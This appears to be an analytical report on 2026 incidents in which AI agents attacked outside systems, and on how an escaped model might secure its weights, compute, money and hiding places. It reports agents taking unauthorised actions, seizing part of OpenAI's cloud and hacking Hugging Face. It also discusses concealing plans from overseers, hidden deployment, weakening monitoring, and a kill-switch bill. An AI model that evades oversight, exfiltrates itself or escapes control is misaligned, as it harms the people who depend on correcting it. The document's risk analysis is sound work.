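The incident rates in Anthropic's first search and UK AISI's exercise are not directly comparable. Models attacked outsiders in 6 of 141,006 runs in Anthropic's search, or about 1 in 23,500, and in 10 of 122 runs in UK AISI's exercise, or about 1 in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but the two cases involved different models doing different tasks, with the internet open to every agent in one case and to an unknown share in the other.

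Even the rate for one model in one exercise is uncertain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs had been independent, that would be compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35%, but they weren't, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

The larger search, which found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, doesn't show how often customers' agents would do this either. The transcripts came from Anthropic's own training and testing, and in most of them the model probably had no access to the internet and no reason to seek it. A customer's agent may have a browser, a company password and a deadline, which make an incident more likely. But it also usually has filters that these tests removed, and it seldom has orders to break into anything, which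 makes an incident less likely. The incidents don't show which effect is larger.

Disclosure also distorts the picture, because a company that never searches for such incidents will have none to disclose, and its record will look cleaner than Anthropic's. The organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the public knows about them only because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. Some other testers have also searched. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI had scanned around 40,000 of its past transcripts for similar behaviour.

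To estimate how often agents break into other systems in ordinary use, somebody would have to check a random sample of real customers' agent jobs for unauthorized access. That would be expensive, and customers might object to strangers reading their records. The sample would also have to be very large to catch rare break-ins.

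## What would turn an escape into a lasting loss of control

In every incident that companies disclosed in 2026, the model kept running on machines that its developer or tester controlled, as far as anyone has reported, so somebody could stop it by ending the run. To keep running after its operators tried to stop it, an escaped model would need a copy of its weights, chips to run them on, and money or stolen access to keep the chips running. Its copies would have to survive a search. Eventually it would also need some control over the power stations and factories that computers depend on. Sceptics mostly doubt that a model could gain this control, and raise few objections to the claim that it could copy itself.

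### Copying the weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. Some published models use half a byte per parameter, which halves the time. The leading closed models may be larger, but their developers don't usually publish the sizes.

| File | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
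|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, one byte each | 1.8 hours | 64 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 4.6 days | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

So the size of the file is a poor defence on a fast connection, but a fairly good one if the developer limits how quickly data can leave. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits for the systems that hold its weights. A transfer that takes nine days might still finish before anyone notices, since OpenAI took eleven days to notice what its agents were doing in July.

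A speed limit also fails if an agent can change it, and in July agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. According to Platformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that the public evidence doesn't rule out agents having copied their own weights or left hidden copies running inside the company. He is right, but mainly because OpenAI has published little about the episode. Nobody has produced evidence of such copies, and control of those systems may not have included access to the weights.

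Speed limits don't help with weights that are already public. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, switched off his laptop's Wi-Fi in front of a journalist to show that a model from the French company Mistral still worked, according to OODA Loop. Anyone can do the same with a small model, and a company with better hardware can run a large one. The developer can't recall such a model. If it later did harm on a stranger's server, somebody would have put it there on purpose, which supports those who worry more about human misuse. But because developers have released models publicly, weights outside their control are already common.

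### Chips and the rent

Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, or weights, which take up about a terabyte. The chips running it need fast access to the weights, so in practice the weights have to fit in the chips' own memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. It takes eight of them, with 1,128 gigabytes in total, to hold the weights and leave some room for the text the model is working on. Moonshot's instructions recommended sixteen for very long texts. A server with eight H200s costs several hundred thousand dollars.

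Renting chips is easier. If a chip costs $3 an hour, eight cost $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month. A criminal gang or a company could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a program that starts with no money.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, describes how an AI agent might earn money online, pay its running costs and use what remained to start new copies. In the paper's example, an agent earns $5 for a job such as designing a poster and pays 75 cents to keep running. Paying for the rented server above would take about 115 such jobs a day. An agent could spend far less by paying a company for access to a hosted model, but the company could then cut it off.

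The law is less of an obstacle to an escaped AI holding money than the practical difficulty of getting it. Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that AI agents cannot legally hold assets. But whoever has the key to cryptocurrency controls it in practice, and a model running on stolen weights would already be outside the law. When Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency, it failed to get any and used a free email service instead.

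Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, takes the possibility of a lasting loss of control seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he imagines escaped agents forming "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, he gives Omohundro's reason for expecting agents to hold on to money and copies of themselves, but having a reason to acquire resources doesn't mean an agent can acquire them. For now, the need for hardware and the cost of renting it support the sceptics' case, but only slightly, because an agent that is good at stealing passwords could use someone else's chips until the owner noticed the charges.

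### Hiding from a search

Nobody has yet had to hunt for an escaped model, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary malware. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. It infected millions of computers anyway, and years later security firms were still finding it on hundreds of thousands. Many of the machines belonged to people who never updated them.

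Conficker, though, was tiny and could run on an ordinary office PC. A trillion-parameter model runs at a useful speed only on machines like the eight-chip server, whose owners pay for the electricity and want the capacity for themselves. A model small enough to hide almost anywhere is still weak or slow, as Anthropic's experiment with Android TV boxes showed. This trade-off between hiding and ability helps defenders today but will help them less as small models improve.

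An escaped model would be harder to stop on a rented server. If it paid its bill, it would probably look to the cloud company much like any customer running an open-weight model. The company could shut it down within a minute of identifying the account, but identifying it might take weeks. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) considers a worse case, in which an agent runs on decentralised networks built so that no single party can override what runs on them. These networks still run on machines that somebody owns, and a large model would need many expensive ones.

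Neither side has tested its position. People would learn more from exercises in which one team hides a running model and another team looks for it than from further argument. The exercises wouldn't require a model that tries to hide itself.

### Power stations, mines and people

Gyges's point that people can unplug today's AI has a more ambitious version. The blogger apxhard, in *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand how much it depends on people and behave itself:

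1. An AI can't pursue any goal after it has been destroyed, so it has to protect itself.
2. Protecting itself means protecting the data centres, the power stations, the chip factories and the mines that supply them, along with the people who work there.
3. The AI could never map all of these dependencies.
4. Replacing the people with robots would mean staking everything on a plan it couldn't test beforehand.
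5. So the safest course is to keep people happy.

The second step is well supported. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, which rely on machines sold only by the Dutch company ASML. Chips also wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption meant a dead chip, which surely overstates the losses, about 9% of the chips would fail each year and half would be gone in a little over seven years. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, because grids need people to run and repair them all year round. No robot workforce could take over all the work of making chips and supplying power in 2026.

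This argument gives strong reason to doubt that an AI could soon do without humanity, but weaker reason to expect it to behave well. An AI that depended on people to keep the power on could still deceive them, steal from them or resist correction.

The argument also requires a very prudent AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not prudent, and some accepted the likely end of their own runs to help the others. Zador and LeCun argue from evolution that AI has no survival instinct, so a sceptic can't easily combine their argument with apxhard's, in which the AI is cautious because it puts its own survival first. No one has tested whether a far more capable system would weigh the risks as apxhard does.

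Gyges's simpler version of the argument assumes only that people are able and willing to shut the AI down, whether or not the AI is prudent. They are able to when they know which machines to switch off. If they didn't know, they might have to switch off a large share of the world's data centres, which also handle payments and hospital records. Nobody has tried that, and it would do enormous damage even if it worked.

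### Waiting, or spreading first

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the off-switch argument in *Can we just pull the plug?*, another online supplement to their book. They first question whether companies would be willing to use the switch. The AI systems people use run in corporate data centres, and companies don't like to turn off systems that earn them money.

Developers' record of shutting down AI systems in 2026 is mixed. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both for every customer. So a developer can switch off a hosted model quickly, even a profitable one, when a government insists. But OpenAI's staff, who were under no such order, saw on 27 June that agents had taken over a package store and let the run continue.

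Their main reply is that a smarter-than-human AI would know about the off switch, so it would conceal its plans until it could get away. By the time anyone noticed, it might have code running elsewhere on the internet, shelter in a rogue state's data centre, or smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

This follows fairly naturally, but only if several premises hold. The AI must have a goal that lasts for months and conflicts with what people want, and it must hide that goal through every test. The smaller copies must still be capable enough to matter. Nobody has demonstrated this combination, and the July agents did nearly the opposite, attacking within days and writing their reasoning into the logs.

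Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that those agents weren't intelligent enough to wait. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test, because a model that behaves perfectly could be obedient or could be waiting for a better chance. If abilities improve gradually, the argument can be partly tested, because some models should try to hide long-term plans before they are good at it, and developers should catch some of them. There may be no such clumsy attempts to catch if abilities jump. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether abilities will improve gradually or suddenly.

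In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport argues that "we have no idea how to create" superintelligent machines and that they may not be possible at all. If he is right, the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe won't arrive soon. But a model wouldn't need superintelligence to rent servers and be a nuisance for months, so his objection applies more to the worst case than to lesser ones.

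### A copy that never leaves the company

Agents could avoid most of these obstacles by working on an AI company's own chips without its knowledge. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July break-in, worries about this kind of hidden deployment. When the investigators published their findings in late August, she wrote separately that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company.

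From there, the hidden agents might weaken the monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents might gain control of the company and its next models. Governments and armies that relied on those models would then be vulnerable too.

In this scenario, the AI's weights never have to leave the company's data center. The company pays for the electricity and chips, and power station workers keep working because they don't know anything is wrong. The AI still depends on people, but that dependence does little to limit it while they are supplying it by mistake.

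The July takeover of part of OpenAI's cloud systems is some evidence for the first step, but the agents hardly tried to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators, though this is a guess, because the agents had a different aim.

The later steps are conjecture. If the scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole scenario has a 26% chance. At 50% per step, the chance falls below 2%. Nobody knows whether either per-step figure is close to the truth. Cotra later clarified that the six months applied only to the hidden deployment, not to a takeover.

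Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that "this might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". She studies loss-of-control threats at METR and used to run an AI safety programme at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, so she took the danger seriously long before July. She has also seen records of the incident that almost nobody else outside OpenAI has seen.

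### What other experts expect

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most specific public warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the July agents but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

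Most hijacked computers couldn't run a large model. The model would have to direct them from more capable chips elsewhere, perhaps its developer's own, and switching those chips off would leave a lot of ordinary malware with no model directing it. That makes Amodei's scenario easier to reach than a lasting escape, and easier to recover from. He calls it a worry and names the period from March to September 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

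Amodei has conflicting interests. He sells the technology he warns about, and the warning makes it sound powerful. He also wants governments to make competitors let outside evaluators work inside their companies, as Anthropic has already committed to do. But he is asking for slower progress, which would cost Anthropic money too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train and inspect it, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Khlaaf and the other critics of OpenAI's engineering could agree with most of that.

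Ng is much calmer. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, in the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI, comments that "nothing here was autonomous in a way that was completely uncontrollable", since people had trained the models to find weaknesses and removed safeguards. The word "completely" matters because OpenAI did regain control. In a written statement to the US Senate, Ng compared AI models to electric motors. He argued that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or a weapon, so governments should regulate the devices and weapons, not the motors.

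That view is sensible for many uses of AI but less helpful for escape, where the risk depends largely on how powerful the model is. Making a motor bigger doesn't make it more able to escape, but newer AI models have become much better at copying themselves or other models onto strangers' machines. Ng builds and invests in AI start-ups and campaigns for open models, so strict rules on large models could cost him money.

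Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a middle position. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want societies to rely less on containing AI and more on resilience. Against an escaped model, resilience would mean well-patched networks and hospitals that can work for a week without those networks, which would help whichever side is right about motives.

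Their argument about pace is weaker here. Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI because somebody has to adopt it, but an intruder doesn't wait for adoption, and slow institutions also take longer to patch their systems. The three were announcing a new research organisation founded on this outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, to treating AI as something like a separate species.

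The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before the summer's break-ins, judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. Its judgment about the systems of that time is more reassuring because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is among the more worried of the leading researchers.

Surveys offer only limited evidence about this risk. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen specifically because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is one way of reaching the first, so it can't be more likely. The answers evidently reflect concern more than calculation.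 Most of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and the survey predates the AI agents of 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the July break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), cites the incident, but the bill's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

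The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to keep the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order a shutdown, and defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

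All of this relies on the company being able to reach every running copy. That is roughly true for a hosted model, as Anthropic showed in June, though OpenAI overlooked one version of its prototype for several days after shutting down the rest. It is no longer true once a copy runs on a machine the company doesn't control. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that clever models might copy themselves across the internet or disable the switch. A company could meet a legal duty to switch off its own servers while a copy kept running elsewhere. The bill counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, so the government might at least hear about the theft before the copies had spread far.

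The bill's definitions are oddly broad in one respect and oddly narrow in another. The bill describes loss of control as an AI pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, and sets no minimum level of damage. Under a literal reading, a coding agent that cheated on a customer's tests could trigger a report to Homeland Security. Yet incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July break-in began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the break-in also involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

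OpenAI might still have had to report it. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, which doesn't seem to fit a test whose agents were running commands on another company's servers. The test also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase. Congress could close the gap by specifying that an activity no longer counts as testing once it reaches an outsider's systems.

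The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass, somebody will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.
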